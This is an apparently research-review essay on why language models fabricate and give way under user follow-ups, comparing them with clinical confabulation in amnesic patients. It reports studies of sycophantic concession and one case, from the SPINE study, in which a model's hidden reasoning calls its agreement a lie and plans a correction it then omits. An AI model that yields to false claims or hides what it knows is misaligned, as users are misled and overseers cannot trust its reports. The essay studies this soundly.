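The two biases suggest why the user's wording matters so much. "How many people took part?" doesn't challenge the model's answer, so the model is likely to keep a citation it can see. "I don't think that's right" might make it retract a real citation as easily as an invented one. The Gemma results are limited evidence about ordinary chats, though, because users don't state their accuracy as a percentage and most questions have more than two possible answers.

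A confident tone does not help the user much either. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that a model's stated confidence predicted whether it would stand by an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct.

### Which kinds of pressure work

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic comparison. It tested eight recent models on 200 questions with hidden reasoning switched off. After the first answer, a scripted user pushed a particular wrong answer or opinion three times, sometimes adding a fallacious argument or an emotional appeal. Models adopted the user's position in 15.0% of conversations with plain repetition, 12.9% with fallacies and 13.2% with emotional appeals, and the kind of question made far more difference than the kind of pressure.

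| Question | Model ended up adopting the user's answer (%) |
|---|---|
| Established fact | 1.3 |
| Puzzle where one clue refutes the user | 6.4 |
| Quantity that nobody can know | 8.0 |
| Contested policy | 13.1 |
| Puzzle where several clues must be combined | 29.7 |
| Personal choice | 77.0 |

Many of the concessions on hard puzzles came when the model had no reliable answer. Models conceded in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could usually solve and 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they could hardly ever solve. Yang and colleagues also ran two of the models at maximum reasoning effort, and neither conceded on any puzzle. More reasoning may help less when a model has invented a study, because it can't check whether the study exists without a search tool.

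Of these questions, the ones about unknowable quantities come closest to testing fabrication. Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.5-397B never asserted the user's number, while Gemini 3 Flash asserted it in 35.6% of conversations. However, the user supplied the number, as with the false film scenes in HAUNT.

Models differ in which kinds of pressure sway them most. In the study of two small models, asking "Are you sure?" made the Qwen model change about half of its correct answers, more than appeals to authority or emotion did. The Llama model changed its answers more often after emotional appeals than after "Are you sure?" In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested eight kinds of message on nine reasoning models. Suggesting a specific wrong answer was the most or second most effective for every model, and claiming to be an expert was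 generally the least effective.

A wrong answer can sway a model even when no one is named as its source. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), a single unattributed repetition of a wrong answer swayed models in 91.6% of cases, compared with 51.3% for one named speaker. *Who Flips?* (2026) found that seven leading models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers after reading a coherent argument for a wrong one. They did so more often when the prompt presented the argument as the model's own.

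Many of these changes don't last. Li and colleagues challenged each correct answer eight times. Claude 4.5 changed 347 of its 664 correct answers at least once, and in 94 of those cases it switched between right and wrong three or more times. GPT-OSS-120B changed only 30 of 621. For every model, the most common pattern was to be wrong for at least two rounds and then recover. A study that stopped after one challenge would count many of these cases as failures.

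Models accept more false beliefs the longer a user argues with them. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had a language model play a user who holds a mistaken belief and makes a new argument for it every turn, for up to 25 turns. The table shows the share of 100 false beliefs that each model had accepted by a given turn.

| Model | By turn 5 (%) | By turn 10 (%) | By turn 25 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
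| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 93 | 97 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 76 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 62 | 74 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 45 | 65 |

These figures include a few cases (2 to 8 per model) in which the first answer already lacked the correction. They can also only rise, because each conversation ended when the model gave in, leaving it no chance to recover. In Yang and colleagues' conversations, by contrast, 84% of the final concessions began straight after the first push. The results probably differ because their user kept repeating one claim, while the user in SPINE kept finding new arguments.

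Models that give in don't always do so out of ignorance. Tang and colleagues analysed turns in which a model gave in and, where they could read the hidden reasoning, found the correct position still there in 50% to 89% of them. In one conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that traffic lights detect cars by their metal, but by turn 12 it had agreed that the lights weigh cars. In its hidden reasoning, it described this agreement as a lie and planned to add a corrective note, then left the note out of its reply.

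### SpikeScore and answers that keep changing

So far the challenges have mostly targeted correct answers. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, looked at what happens when the first answer is wrong. They continued each conversation to 20 turns with general prompts that didn't supply a correct answer, such as "Great! Continue.", "What's the next step?" and "Reflect on what you have said so far." Conversations that began with a wrong answer tended to be less stable, with low confidence and repeated reversals.

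To measure this, they used an existing classifier called SAPLMA, which reads a model's activations and estimates the probability that an answer is hallucinated. If Sₖ is the estimate at turn k, then:

SpikeScore = the largest value of |Sₖ₊₁ − 2Sₖ + Sₖ₋₁| in the conversation

This picks out sharp turns in the estimate. Three successive values of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3 give |0.3 − 1.6 + 0.2| = 1.1. A steady climb of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 gives zero, as does a constant 0.8. On average, SpikeScore was more than twice as high for conversations that started with a hallucination.

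Deng and colleagues tested it on six sets of questions, covering trivia, common sense, reading and mathematics. They trained the classifier on one set and tested on the other five. The table gives the average AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Model | SAPLMA alone | ICR Probe, the strongest rival | SpikeScore |
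|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

The follow-ups improve SAPLMA a lot, but SpikeScore clearly beats its strongest rival on only two of the four models. SpikeScore does about as well on models trained to stay consistent across turns, so the fluctuations aren't just due to a lack of that training.

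These results are evidence that fabrications do not generally become more fixed once a model has stated them. If they did, the estimates would tend to settle, and conversations that started with an error would not fluctuate more than the others. An AUROC of 0.75 to 0.79 still leaves many exceptions, which could include a fabrication that a model defends steadily for 20 turns, because it would produce no spike.

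A model's answer can also remain unstable after a correct retraction. In one dialogue, a user asked a model which satirical musical Kyle Jarrow wrote about L. Ron Hubbard, and it answered *The Book of Mormon*. Asked to reflect, it named the right show, *A Very Merry Unauthorized Children's Scientology Pageant*, and noted the contradiction. When the user wrote "Good. What's the next step?", the model went back to *The Book of Mormon* and explained away the 2003 date in the question by suggesting that "early influences" might account for it.

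In another case, a model dated the separation of the Vatican's Secret Archives to 2014, corrected this to the early 17th century, and then returned to 2014, arguing that "moved" could mean "moved online". In five of the six dialogues that Deng and colleagues print, the model corrects itself and then reverts. They chose these dialogues as illustrations and don't report how often the pattern occurs. They also label any answer that disagrees with the reference "hallucinated", including bad arithmetic. It is safer to conclude that models often waver on wrong answers, and can invent new support for a wrong answer even after correcting it.

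### Branching from the first false answer

To find out what keeps a false answer in place, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, compared several continuations of the same conversation. They call their method Knowledge Answer Divergence (KAD). It has four steps:

1. The model answers a factual question in two different wordings. The question counts only if both answers are right.
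2. A user pushes a chosen false answer up to four times, first by contradicting the model, then by claiming certainty, insisting, and citing a trusted reference.
3. As soon as the model explicitly adopts the false answer, the researchers save the conversation.
4. They start separate continuations from that saved point, so that no test affects another.

Models differed greatly in how often they reached the third step. Llama 3.2 3B adopted the false answer on 95.8% of the questions that counted, and Qwen 3.5 9B on 55.4%. On a separate set of questions, two Gemma 4 models did so about 4% of the time.

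In the main comparison, the researchers edited the saved history and ended each version with the same request to answer from the model's own knowledge and disregard any prior claims. The neutral history kept only the question and the reply "I have noted the question."

| Correct answers | Full history | Question and first correct answer | Neutral history | No history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B (46 cases) | 16 | 32 | 42 | 41 |
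| DeepSeek-R1 8B (34 cases) | 30 | 34 | 33 | 32 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B (31 cases) | 27 | 31 | 30 | 29 |

Llama still had the facts, since it gave the right answer in 42 of 46 cases once the argument was removed. The other two models also did slightly better with a neutral history, but those differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, which is needed because testing several differences at once makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. With only 31 cases, a gap of 27 against 30 could be chance or a small real effect.

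Llama's result with its first correct answer in context is odd, because that answer should have helped. One possible explanation is that the instruction to disregard prior claims also applied to the model's own correct answer. This difference wasn't statistically significant after correction either.

The full history contains both the user's pressure and the model's own false answer. An earlier run with five small models roughly separates their effects. With the full history, the models answered 68 of 126 cases correctly. Replacing the user's last push with neutral text, but keeping the model's false answer, raised this to 78. Deleting that final exchange raised it to 96, and starting afresh raised it to 114. The increase from 78 to 96 suggests that the model's own false answer caused some of the errors, which fits the experiments on consistency pressure.

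#### Why "not recovered" often meant abstaining

Of the 58 replies in that run that were not correct with the full history, 36 abstained or hedged, 20 repeated the false answer and two gave some other answer. KAD counts a case as recovered only if the model commits to an accepted answer, so abstentions count as failures, as false answers do. In one case, Llama 3.2 3B first answered correctly that Archduke Franz Ferdinand was assassinated in Sarajevo, then accepted Belgrade under pressure. When asked again, it mentioned Sarajevo but did not commit to it. In a new conversation, it gave Sarajevo confidently.

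For a user, hedging between Sarajevo and Belgrade is much better than insisting on Belgrade, but a single recovery rate doesn't distinguish between the two. The proportion of each also varied between runs. In the later comparison in the table, Llama failed 30 times with the full history and gave the false answer in 17 of those cases.

#### What a fresh conversation can and can't repair

Starting a new chat doesn't reliably help. In the 87 cases where six larger models accepted a false answer, they then answered correctly 79 times with the conversation history and 75 times without it. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj also tested a policy on two small models that automatically asked the question again in two new conversations whenever the model changed its answer. This reduced persistent false answers from 2 in 200 to none. But when the user's correction had been right, accuracy fell from 163 in 200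 to zero, because the new conversations left out the good corrections too.

KAD also includes only facts the model could state before the argument began. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, studied the model's own errors. Qwen2.5-7B answered 81 trivia questions incorrectly and was still wrong when the user asked again. Further requests corrected two of these errors, and a fresh chat corrected none. Supplying the correct answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording.

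In a new conversation, a model can return to a correct answer that it gave up during an argument, but it can't recall something it never knew. An invented study is closer to Tran's case, so a user who asked again in a new chat might get another invented reference.

When Tran explicitly offered the option to abstain, the model abstained on 94% of its persistent errors, but also on 62% of the questions it had answered correctly both times.

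Supplying the answer works so well partly because models tend to follow whatever answer the user states. In another KAD experiment, three small models that had adopted a falsehood accepted a true correction given without evidence in 108 of 115 cases. When the user repeated a false claim alongside verified evidence against it, the models answered correctly in only 24 of 115. A model may therefore accept a correction without weighing the evidence for it.

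### What each follow-up is likely to produce

In the table below, "evidence" means at least one experiment measured the reply, usually with short factual answers. "Inference" means the entry is based on recorded cases, selected dialogues or reasoning from related experiments.

| Follow-up | After a wrong or fabricated answer | After a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Request for detail | Adds invented detail (inference) | Adds detail, with ordinary errors (inference) |
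| Request for a source | Names an invented or irrelevant source (inference) | Names a real source that may not support every detail (inference) |
| "Are you sure?" | Usually stays wrong, by repeating or switching (evidence) | Repeats, though some models often switch to a wrong answer (evidence) |
| Request to reflect | May correct itself and later revert (inference) | Repeats, with small changes (inference) |
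| User states a wrong answer | Often adopts it if it can't check the claim (evidence) | Leading models mostly keep well-known facts, but small ones often give way (evidence) |
| User states the right answer | Usually adopts it (evidence) | Repeats (evidence) |
| Report that a cited source can't be found | Retracts, switches or explains away (inference) | May withdraw a real source (inference) |
| Same question in a new conversation | Usually makes an error again if it lacks the knowledge (evidence) | Usually gives the right answer again, even after an argument (evidence) |

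## Provoked confabulation in patients and how far it fits models

A patient who confabulates, like a model that has invented a study, may add details when asked, explain away contrary evidence or give in. Doctors call a confabulation provoked if it comes in answer to a question or a memory test.

Confabulation usually occurs alongside amnesia, a severe loss of memory in someone who can otherwise speak and reason fairly normally. The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described it in 1889, mainly in heavy drinkers. Korsakoff's syndrome, named after him, is a lasting amnesia caused by a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1). Heavy drinking is the best-known cause of this deficiency, but malnutrition and prolonged vomiting can also lead to it. According to Psychiatric Times' *Confabulation*, a review for clinicians, patients with the syndrome usually stop confabulating in its chronic stage even though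 their memory remains poor. Memory loss alone therefore doesn't explain why they confabulate.

### From two kinds of confabulation to four

In 1901 the German psychiatrist Karl Bonhoeffer described a "confabulation of embarrassment", in which a patient covers a memory gap exposed by a question. He distinguished it from a spontaneous kind that goes far beyond filling a gap and is often fantastic. In *Confabulation* (1972), Berlyne complained that psychiatrists used the term widely but defined it poorly, and he made a similar distinction. He described "momentary" confabulations, which answered a question and drew on the patient's real past, and "fantastic" ones, which were grandiose and unprompted. In 1987 Michael Kopelman renamed the two kinds "provoked" and "spontaneous". He noted that provoked confabulations resemble the mistakes healthy people make when recalling something after a long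 delay.

"Provoked" confabulation covers errors that may have little in common except that a question prompted them. One patient adds a wrong word when recalling a list, and another, asked about yesterday, describes a day at an office he left years ago. In 2008 the neurologist Armin Schnider proposed a scheme of four forms of confabulation that separates these two errors, and *Forms of confabulation* (Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues, 2012) tested it. The examples below come from that study and two others: *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations* (Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod, 1996) and *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015).

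| Form | What the patient does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Adds wrong items in a memory test | A woman "recalled" words that came from other tests, some of them days old |
| Momentary confabulation | Says something false in answer to a question or remark | A woman of 67, asked how her illness began, said a sore throat had kept her off school and her mother had called the doctor |
| Behaviourally spontaneous confabulation | Acts on a false idea and is disoriented | A woman whose children were all adults packed her suitcase to go and feed her little boy |
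| Fantastic confabulation | Tells a wildly implausible story | A man said that armed soldiers had landed in his garden by helicopter to kill him because he was a spy |

A model's answer to a follow-up question most resembles a momentary confabulation, which is also the form that doctors report most often.

Several researchers do not accept this scheme and regard spontaneous confabulation as a severe form of the provoked kind. Dalla Barba and La Corte classify confabulations by content instead, and argue that most of them, prompted or not, are habits that the patient mistakes for particular events. For example, a patient who has been in hospital for weeks might say he went to work yesterday, because for years he worked most days. In one study they cite, bizarre or fantastic stories accounted for less than 5% of confabulations.

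The rest can be hard to spot. One patient, M.G., was waiting for a brain scan when he told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital to bring a friend. He said the friend's neurologist had noticed that M.G. had problems too and sent him for a scan. There was no friend, but the radiologist suspected nothing.

### Two studies of amnesic patients

Schnider and colleagues tested 16 patients with severe amnesia at a rehabilitation unit in Bern. They counted patients as spontaneous confabulators only if they had ever acted on a confabulation. Announcing a speech to parliament didn't count unless the patient also did something about it, such as packing a suitcase for the trip. Six patients met this criterion. The researchers measured provoked confabulation by counting the wrong words each patient added when recalling a list. Healthy people add about one.

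Two of the six spontaneous confabulators added no more wrong words than healthy people do. Three of the five patients who added the most wrong words had never acted on a false belief. Since spontaneous confabulation and adding wrong words can each occur without the other, one is unlikely to be just a milder form of the other.

A different test did distinguish the spontaneous confabulators from the other patients. Patients went through the same series of pictures in two runs, an hour apart, and had to say which pictures had already appeared in the current run. In the second run, spontaneous confabulators kept choosing pictures they had seen only in the first, while the other patients did about as well as healthy people.

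Patients who added more wrong words (intrusions) also tended to recall more right ones. Schnider and colleagues suggest that these patients search a damaged memory more widely and so retrieve more of both. That looks like the trade-off between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, where the model that guessed more got slightly more right and far more wrong. But Nahum and colleagues found no link between intrusions and any of their other measures, so only one small study supports the parallel.

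Schnider and colleagues also tested Bonhoeffer's idea that patients confabulate to cover gaps in memory. They mixed 15 questions about real things with 15 about people, places and words that don't exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" Healthy people answered an average of 0.8 of the 15 fake questions, spontaneous confabulators 3.2 and the other patients 1.1. The differences weren't statistically significant, and nine of the 15 patients answered none. But only five of the patients were spontaneous confabulators, and two of those five answered more fake questions than any healthy person did. A test this small could easily miss a tendency that only some patients have.

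Nahum and colleagues studied 29 amnesic patients in Geneva and measured intrusions (wrong words added to a list) separately from momentary confabulations. They measured the latter with a questionnaire by Gianfranco Dalla Barba that covers the patient's life, general knowledge, and the present time and place. Healthy people normally give no confabulated answers to it, but all 19 patients who completed it gave at least one. Their scores were not significantly related to their number of intrusions. The man with the helicopter story confabulated 21 times on the questionnaire, more than anyone else, but had only one intrusion.

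Momentary confabulations were more common in patients with poor mental flexibility. The researchers measured flexibility with a task in which people join numbers in order, then alternate between numbers and letters. The extra time patients needed for the alternating part accounted for 70% of the variation in their questionnaire scores. That is a strong relationship, though 19 patients are too few to estimate its size reliably.

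The 2012 study also seems to revive the gap-filling theory. Patients who answered more of the fake questions also confabulated more on the questionnaire, with a correlation of 0.69. This doesn't contradict the 1996 result, which concerned intrusions and spontaneous confabulations. But the correlation is fragile. Nahum and colleagues print each patient's scores, and only 15 patients had both. Only four of them answered any fake questions, including the man with the helicopter story, who had the highest score on both tests. Without him, the correlation drops to about 0.30, which could easily be chance in a group of 14.

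### H.W. and his four adopted children

Both studies counted confabulations without following them up. In *Confabulation*, Moscovitch prints part of a 1987 interview in which the interviewer did follow up the confabulations of a patient, H.W., a 61-year-old man with widespread frontal lobe damage after a brain haemorrhage. H.W. had been married for more than 30 years and had four grown children.

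H.W. said he had been married for about four months. Asked about children, he said he had four and joked, "Not bad for 4 months!" He said the eldest was 32 and the youngest 22, which was nearly right. When the interviewer asked how he had managed this in four months, he said the children were adopted. He added that he and his wife had adopted two before the wedding and two after it.

He agreed that this was "a little strange". When the interviewer told him what his records showed, he said a marriage of over 30 years sounded no more reasonable and stood by the four months. Later he said this was his second marriage and that he had divorced his first wife. The interviewer pointed out that divorce would be difficult for a Catholic, and H.W. replied that the first marriage had been invalid.

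Moscovitch calls the four-month marriage a primary confabulation, because it was H.W.'s honest answer to a question. The adoptions were a secondary confabulation and a clear case of explaining away, because they reconciled that answer with the children he knew he had. H.W. also escalated by the test that applies to models, since his claim to have adopted two children before the wedding and two after it could be true only if he had adopted them at all. In both the adoptions and o3's clipboard glitch, the speaker accepts the awkward fact, keeps the false claim and invents something to connect the two.

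But H.W. had to remember what he had said, whereas a model processes the exact text of its earlier answers again. Patients with severe amnesia can lose track of their own stories. H.W. told this interviewer that he didn't particularly remember his wedding, but he described it in some detail in other interviews. If a patient's secondary confabulations depend on the earlier answer, a long enough distraction should prevent them, much as deleting the conversation history would for a model.

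Other patients react differently to a challenge. Moscovitch writes that some cling to their story and others readily drop it in deference to the examiner, usually with striking indifference either way. They become stubborn mainly when they are acting on the confabulation. He adds that when patients don't answer a question correctly, they most often give no answer or a very sparse one. According to an archived entry in StatPearls, a medical reference work, contradicting patients may prolong confabulation because they try to explain their accounts. The interview with H.W. is an example of this, but a single interview can't show how often it happens.

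#### Failing to hold back an answer

Mercer and colleagues proposed in 1977 that confabulating patients have trouble withholding a response and checking it. Such a patient would say whatever came to mind first, even if a moment's thought would rule it out. This could explain why H.W. said "about 4 months". It explains his answer about the adoptions less well, because that answer took some reasoning.

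Mercer's group also ran an experiment that closely resembles a prefill. As Schnider and colleagues describe it, the researchers asked patients very hard questions. In a later session, they repeated the questions that had drawn "I don't know", but claimed that the patient had answered them the first time and the examiner had forgotten to write the answers down. Some patients then supplied an answer, but those who confabulated more were no more likely to do so. They therefore didn't seem especially keen to back up an answer they had supposedly given. Unlike a prefill, the examiner's claim didn't include the supposed answer, so patients had nothing to build on.

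### A treatment that corrects every error

A treatment based on correcting patients should fail if contradicting them simply makes them confabulate more. Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues (2017) tested such a treatment on 20 patients in Granada who had been confabulating for at least three months (*Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*). Ten had nine sessions over three weeks while the other ten waited for treatment.

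In each session, the patient studied 12 items, such as pictures of objects, news stories or personal photographs, and tried to recall them immediately and again ten minutes later. After each attempt, the therapist went through every error and showed the original item again, so that the patient had no reason to doubt the correction. The therapist also advised the patient to think before answering and said that giving no answer was better than guessing.

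The table shows average scores on three test sessions, which used different material and gave no feedback.

| | Confabulations | Correct answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, before | 30.0 | 22.0 | 26.3 |
| Treated, after | 8.1 | 42.6 | 22.3 |
| Waiting, before | 29.9 | 20.9 | 29.5 |
| Waiting, after | 35.5 | 22.0 | 19.2 |

Confabulations fell by almost three quarters in the treated group and rose slightly in the waiting group. Five of the waiting patients later had the treatment, and their average dropped to 11.0. Relatives also reported fewer arguments at home.

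The trial has obvious weaknesses. Triviño and colleagues didn't assign patients to groups at random, but alternately at first and later by where they lived. The therapist knew who was in which group, and the waiting patients got no comparable attention. Still, the difference between the groups is very large, which is good evidence that consistently correcting patients while showing them the evidence doesn't have to make confabulation worse. Triviño and colleagues suspect that occasional correction reinforces it.

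The treated patients got almost twice as many questions right as before and left about as many unanswered, so they must have improved by learning the items better or retrieving them better, not by withholding answers. Models told to be cautious behave differently. The one Tran tested, for example, also stopped giving many answers it had been getting right.

### The comparison as an argument

The case for calling a model's invented answers provoked confabulations goes roughly like this:

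1. The statement answers a question.
2. It fills a gap in memory.
3. Whoever makes it doesn't intend to deceive.
4. Pressing for more produces more.

Confabulating patients supposedly fit this description, and so does a model that gives a sample size for a nonexistent study. For the argument to work, each of the four conditions must hold for both patients and models, and together they must distinguish confabulation from other behaviour. Models don't need to have anything like a brain. A student bluffing through an oral exam meets every condition except the third, so the distinction depends heavily on intent.

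A chat model's fabrications meet the condition of answering a question, but we learn little from this, because the model produces text only in reply to something and its true statements are therefore provoked as well. In patients, the condition separates people who would otherwise look alike. One of Schnider and colleagues' patients invented unrealistic plans for the day whenever somebody asked but, unlike the woman with the suitcase, never tried to carry them out. Models that run for long periods with tools, such as Anthropic's shopkeeper Claudius, are a better match for spontaneous confabulation, because they can act on what they have made up.

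#### Filling a gap

The clinical evidence for gap-filling is weak, even though it sounds like the most natural part of the comparison. Dalla Barba's questionnaire includes questions to which a healthy person would say "I don't know", such as "What did you do on March 13, 1985?" If patients confabulated to fill gaps, they should often invent answers to these questions. Dalla Barba and La Corte report that patients generally say they don't know, as healthy people do. Nahum and colleagues found confabulated answers to such questions so rare that they didn't analyse them separately.

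There are exceptions. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (2023) describes a patient, C, who, like an earlier patient, confabulated unusually often on questions of this kind about his own past. Gap-filling may therefore partly explain confabulation in some people, but it isn't a general explanation.

Dalla Barba and La Corte's account of habits may explain why patients can invent last night's dinner and still admit ignorance about a date in 1985. The question about dinner reminds patients of many dinners, and they mistake a typical one for last night's, while the date reminds them of nothing. Models behave a little like this when they decline to answer about invented items more often than about obscure real ones. Their false details also tend to be typical, such as an ordinary sample size for a psychology experiment. This similarity counts against gap-filling,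 because it suggests that errors come from having plausible material available.

Saying that a model has a gap in its memory is also problematic, as a well-known example based on the game of twenty questions shows. A user asks a model to think of an object, and the model replies that it has one in mind. Unless the system keeps hidden reasoning that names the object, the conversation history doesn't identify it. The model then answers that the object isn't alive, is smaller than a car and belongs indoors. When the user gives up, the model says it was a teapot. If the user reran the last step from the same history, the model might say "a lamp", which fits the answers equally well.

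An amnesic patient playing the same game could choose a teapot and then forget it, so there would be a right answer that the patient once knew. The model had no answer until the end, so it can't have forgotten one. Its activations might have made some objects more likely from the start, but that isn't the same as having picked one. Similarly, H.W.'s wedding was real, and his family could have described it to him, but the nap study never happened, so nobody can remind the model how many people took part.

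Some other model errors match clinical confabulation better. Moscovitch reports general agreement that confabulation is mainly a problem of retrieval, because it affects memories from before the brain damage as well as later ones. Kim and colleagues found that models answer some questions correctly after a simple rewording, which also looks like a failure to retrieve something already learned. So the clinical comparison works best when a model fails to produce a fact it has learned, and worst for wholly invented studies, which are the errors people most often use it to describe.

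Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, defines confabulation without reference to gaps. He points out that a confabulation can be true by luck, as when a patient who has lost access to the facts of his life happens to state his age correctly. In his view, the statement is still a confabulation because it doesn't depend in the right way on an earlier representation of the fact. For a model, one could ask whether different training data would have changed the answer. If the published sample size of a real study had been 80 instead of 64, a model that had learned the figure would output 80. A sample size the model gives for Halvorsen and Reid doesn't depend on a published figure in this way, because there was no report to learn from.

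This fits the definition of fabrication as an unsupported claim, which can also be true by accident. But Bernecker's theory is about people who have the impression that they are remembering. Applying it to a model means either assuming that models have such impressions or dropping that part of the theory.

#### Intending to deceive

Staff at a nursing home called a 73-year-old resident "a liar and a troublemaker" because he told false stories about them, but Psychiatric Times presents him as a patient whose confabulations began after a stroke. Doctors infer that such patients don't intend to deceive partly from the kind of brain damage and partly from behaviour, since a patient who packs a suitcase presumably believes there is somewhere to go. Schnider (2003) writes that these stories seem to reflect an honest view of reality and often guide what patients do. The inference is weaker for people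 who tell such stories without acting on them. Schnider and colleagues couldn't tell from the behaviour of the patient with the unrealistic plans whether she believed them.

The absence of intent to deceive was the one condition that ruled out the bluffing student, but for a model it could mean two things. If models can't intend anything, they all meet the condition, but so does a broken thermometer, and nobody says that thermometers confabulate. If models can have intentions, their honesty has to be checked case by case. Tang and colleagues found hidden reasoning in which DeepSeek V4 Pro described its own agreement with a user as a lie. The model was yielding to the user rather than fabricating, but the finding means we can't assume that a model's false statements are made without intent to deceive.

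#### Pressing for more

Pressing a speaker, by asking for details or by contradicting them, has no single predictable result. H.W. invented adoptions, other patients give in, and Triviño and colleagues' patients confabulated far less after weeks of correction. Models also add claims, switch them or retract them, depending on the model and the question. In both patients and models, pressing sometimes produces more fabrication.

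We can't yet compare how often patients and models invent new claims under follow-up questions. A count of H.W.'s new claims would correspond to F, but a fair comparison would also need T, the count from questions about something true, because he might have invented just as freely about his real job.

### Confabulation or hallucination?

Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, collect the main reasons for calling model errors "confabulation" rather than "hallucination". In medicine, a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there, so the word suggests that models have senses or even consciousness. Confabulation is about what somebody says or remembers. Supporters also consider the term more sensitive to people with mental illness, and point out that healthy people sometimes confabulate too.

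Sui and colleagues propose that false model output, like human confabulation, comes from an impulse to turn incomplete information into a coherent story. As evidence, they compared hallucinated and accurate replies in three collections of dialogue, using a classifier trained on Reddit posts to score how story-like each reply was, from 0 to 1.

| Collection | Who wrote the hallucinated replies | Hallucinated | Accurate |
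|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older models | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 |

The hallucinated replies scored higher in all three datasets. But people wrote the FaithDial replies, so that result isn't direct evidence about models. In HaluEval, where a chat model wrote all the hallucinated replies, the difference nearly disappears. These results are weak evidence that models fabricate out of a drive to tell stories.

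The objection to "confabulation" is that it implies that the speaker has a memory, that the memory is impaired and that the speaker is being honest. All three are doubtful for a model that has invented a study. Sui and colleagues accept that both "confabulation" and "hallucination" are anthropomorphic and come from psychiatry. "Hallucination" is at least the word nearly everyone already uses, although Kim and colleagues' audit shows that people use it loosely. It also fits image-reading models fairly well, because a model that describes an animal missing from the photograph is at least making an error about its input.

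A plain word such as "fabrication" seems better for single false claims because it describes the claim without implying what caused it, although in everyday English it can imply intent. "Confabulation" is more useful as a source of hypotheses about what models will do under questioning.

### What the clinical label predicts

The label "confabulation" is worth keeping if it predicts something that wouldn't already be expected of a program trained to continue text. Some obvious predictions from the comparison with patients fail this test. A network that has learned from coherent text should invent typical details and sometimes explain contradictions away, whether or not it resembles a patient.

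Among the patients Nahum and colleagues studied, how often someone added wrong words when recalling a list had no clear relation to how often they gave false answers to questions. A researcher could test for the same pattern in AI by giving many models a long list of words, asking them to recall it much later in the conversation, and comparing how often they add wrong words with how often they fabricate when questioned. Both rates might fall as models become more capable, simply because more capable models do better at everything. But if the patients are a good guide, the rates should be largely unrelated among models of similar ability.

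Mental flexibility offers another way to test the comparison. Patients who were slow to alternate between numbers and letters confabulated more. If models resemble these patients, then among models with similar knowledge, those that make more mistakes when switching between two rules should fabricate more, although nothing about next-word prediction requires this.

The treatment trial produces the sharpest conflict between the patient and model findings. Suppose a user corrects every fabrication in the first half of a long conversation, shows the model the real source each time, and then asks unrelated questions within the model's knowledge. Triviño and colleagues' patients confabulated less after treatment and answered more questions correctly, without abstaining more, which suggests the model would improve. Sinha and colleagues' running-total task suggests the opposite, because models'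 accuracy fell as the history filled with mistakes. Those histories contained no corrections, so the outcome is open. Testing whether the corrections themselves helped would require a second set of conversations with the same mistakes left uncorrected.

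## Source monitoring: losing track of where a statement came from

H.W. may have come to accept his confabulated four-month marriage as a memory because he misjudged where the idea came from. Psychologists call judging the origin of information source monitoring. People do it when they work out, for example, whether they read something or heard it from a friend. Reality monitoring is the part of source monitoring that separates what a person perceived from what they imagined, thought or said.

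A model that has cited an invented nap study might be making a similar mistake by treating its own earlier sentence as information from a reliable source. Giving a sample size when asked would then naturally follow.

### How people judge where a memory came from

Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed a theory of reality monitoring in 1981. In 1993 Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay extended it to other sources as the source-monitoring framework. They argued that memories aren't labelled with their source, so people have to infer it from what a memory contains. Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2023) summarise the main clues in *Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect*. Memories of real events tend to contain more sights, sounds, feelings and details of the setting, while memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of the thinking that produced them.

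Suppose someone is trying to remember whether they locked the front door. If they remember the key sticking and a neighbour's dog barking, they probably locked it. If they mainly remember thinking they should lock it because the window cleaner was coming, they may only have planned to.

The judgment can go wrong in several ways. A vividly imagined event may have as much sensory detail as a real one, and a real event may leave little detail if the person was distracted. People may also set too low a standard, for example by accepting anything that feels familiar.

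There is little evidence that brain damage causes confabulation in any of these ways, though it plausibly could. Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, reports that tests of source monitoring did not distinguish patients who confabulate from patients who don't. He cites his own unpublished results and a 1997 study by Johnson and two colleagues. The 1997 study is more convincing because Johnson had helped to create the framework.

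### Two rival accounts of failed checking

To remember something like a holiday ten years ago, people often have to search their memory and then check that what comes to mind fits with what else they know. Asaf Gilboa, Morris Moscovitch and colleagues argued in 2006 that confabulating patients fail at this process, which they call strategic retrieval. A working check should have made H.W. notice that a four-month marriage could not have produced a 32-year-old child.

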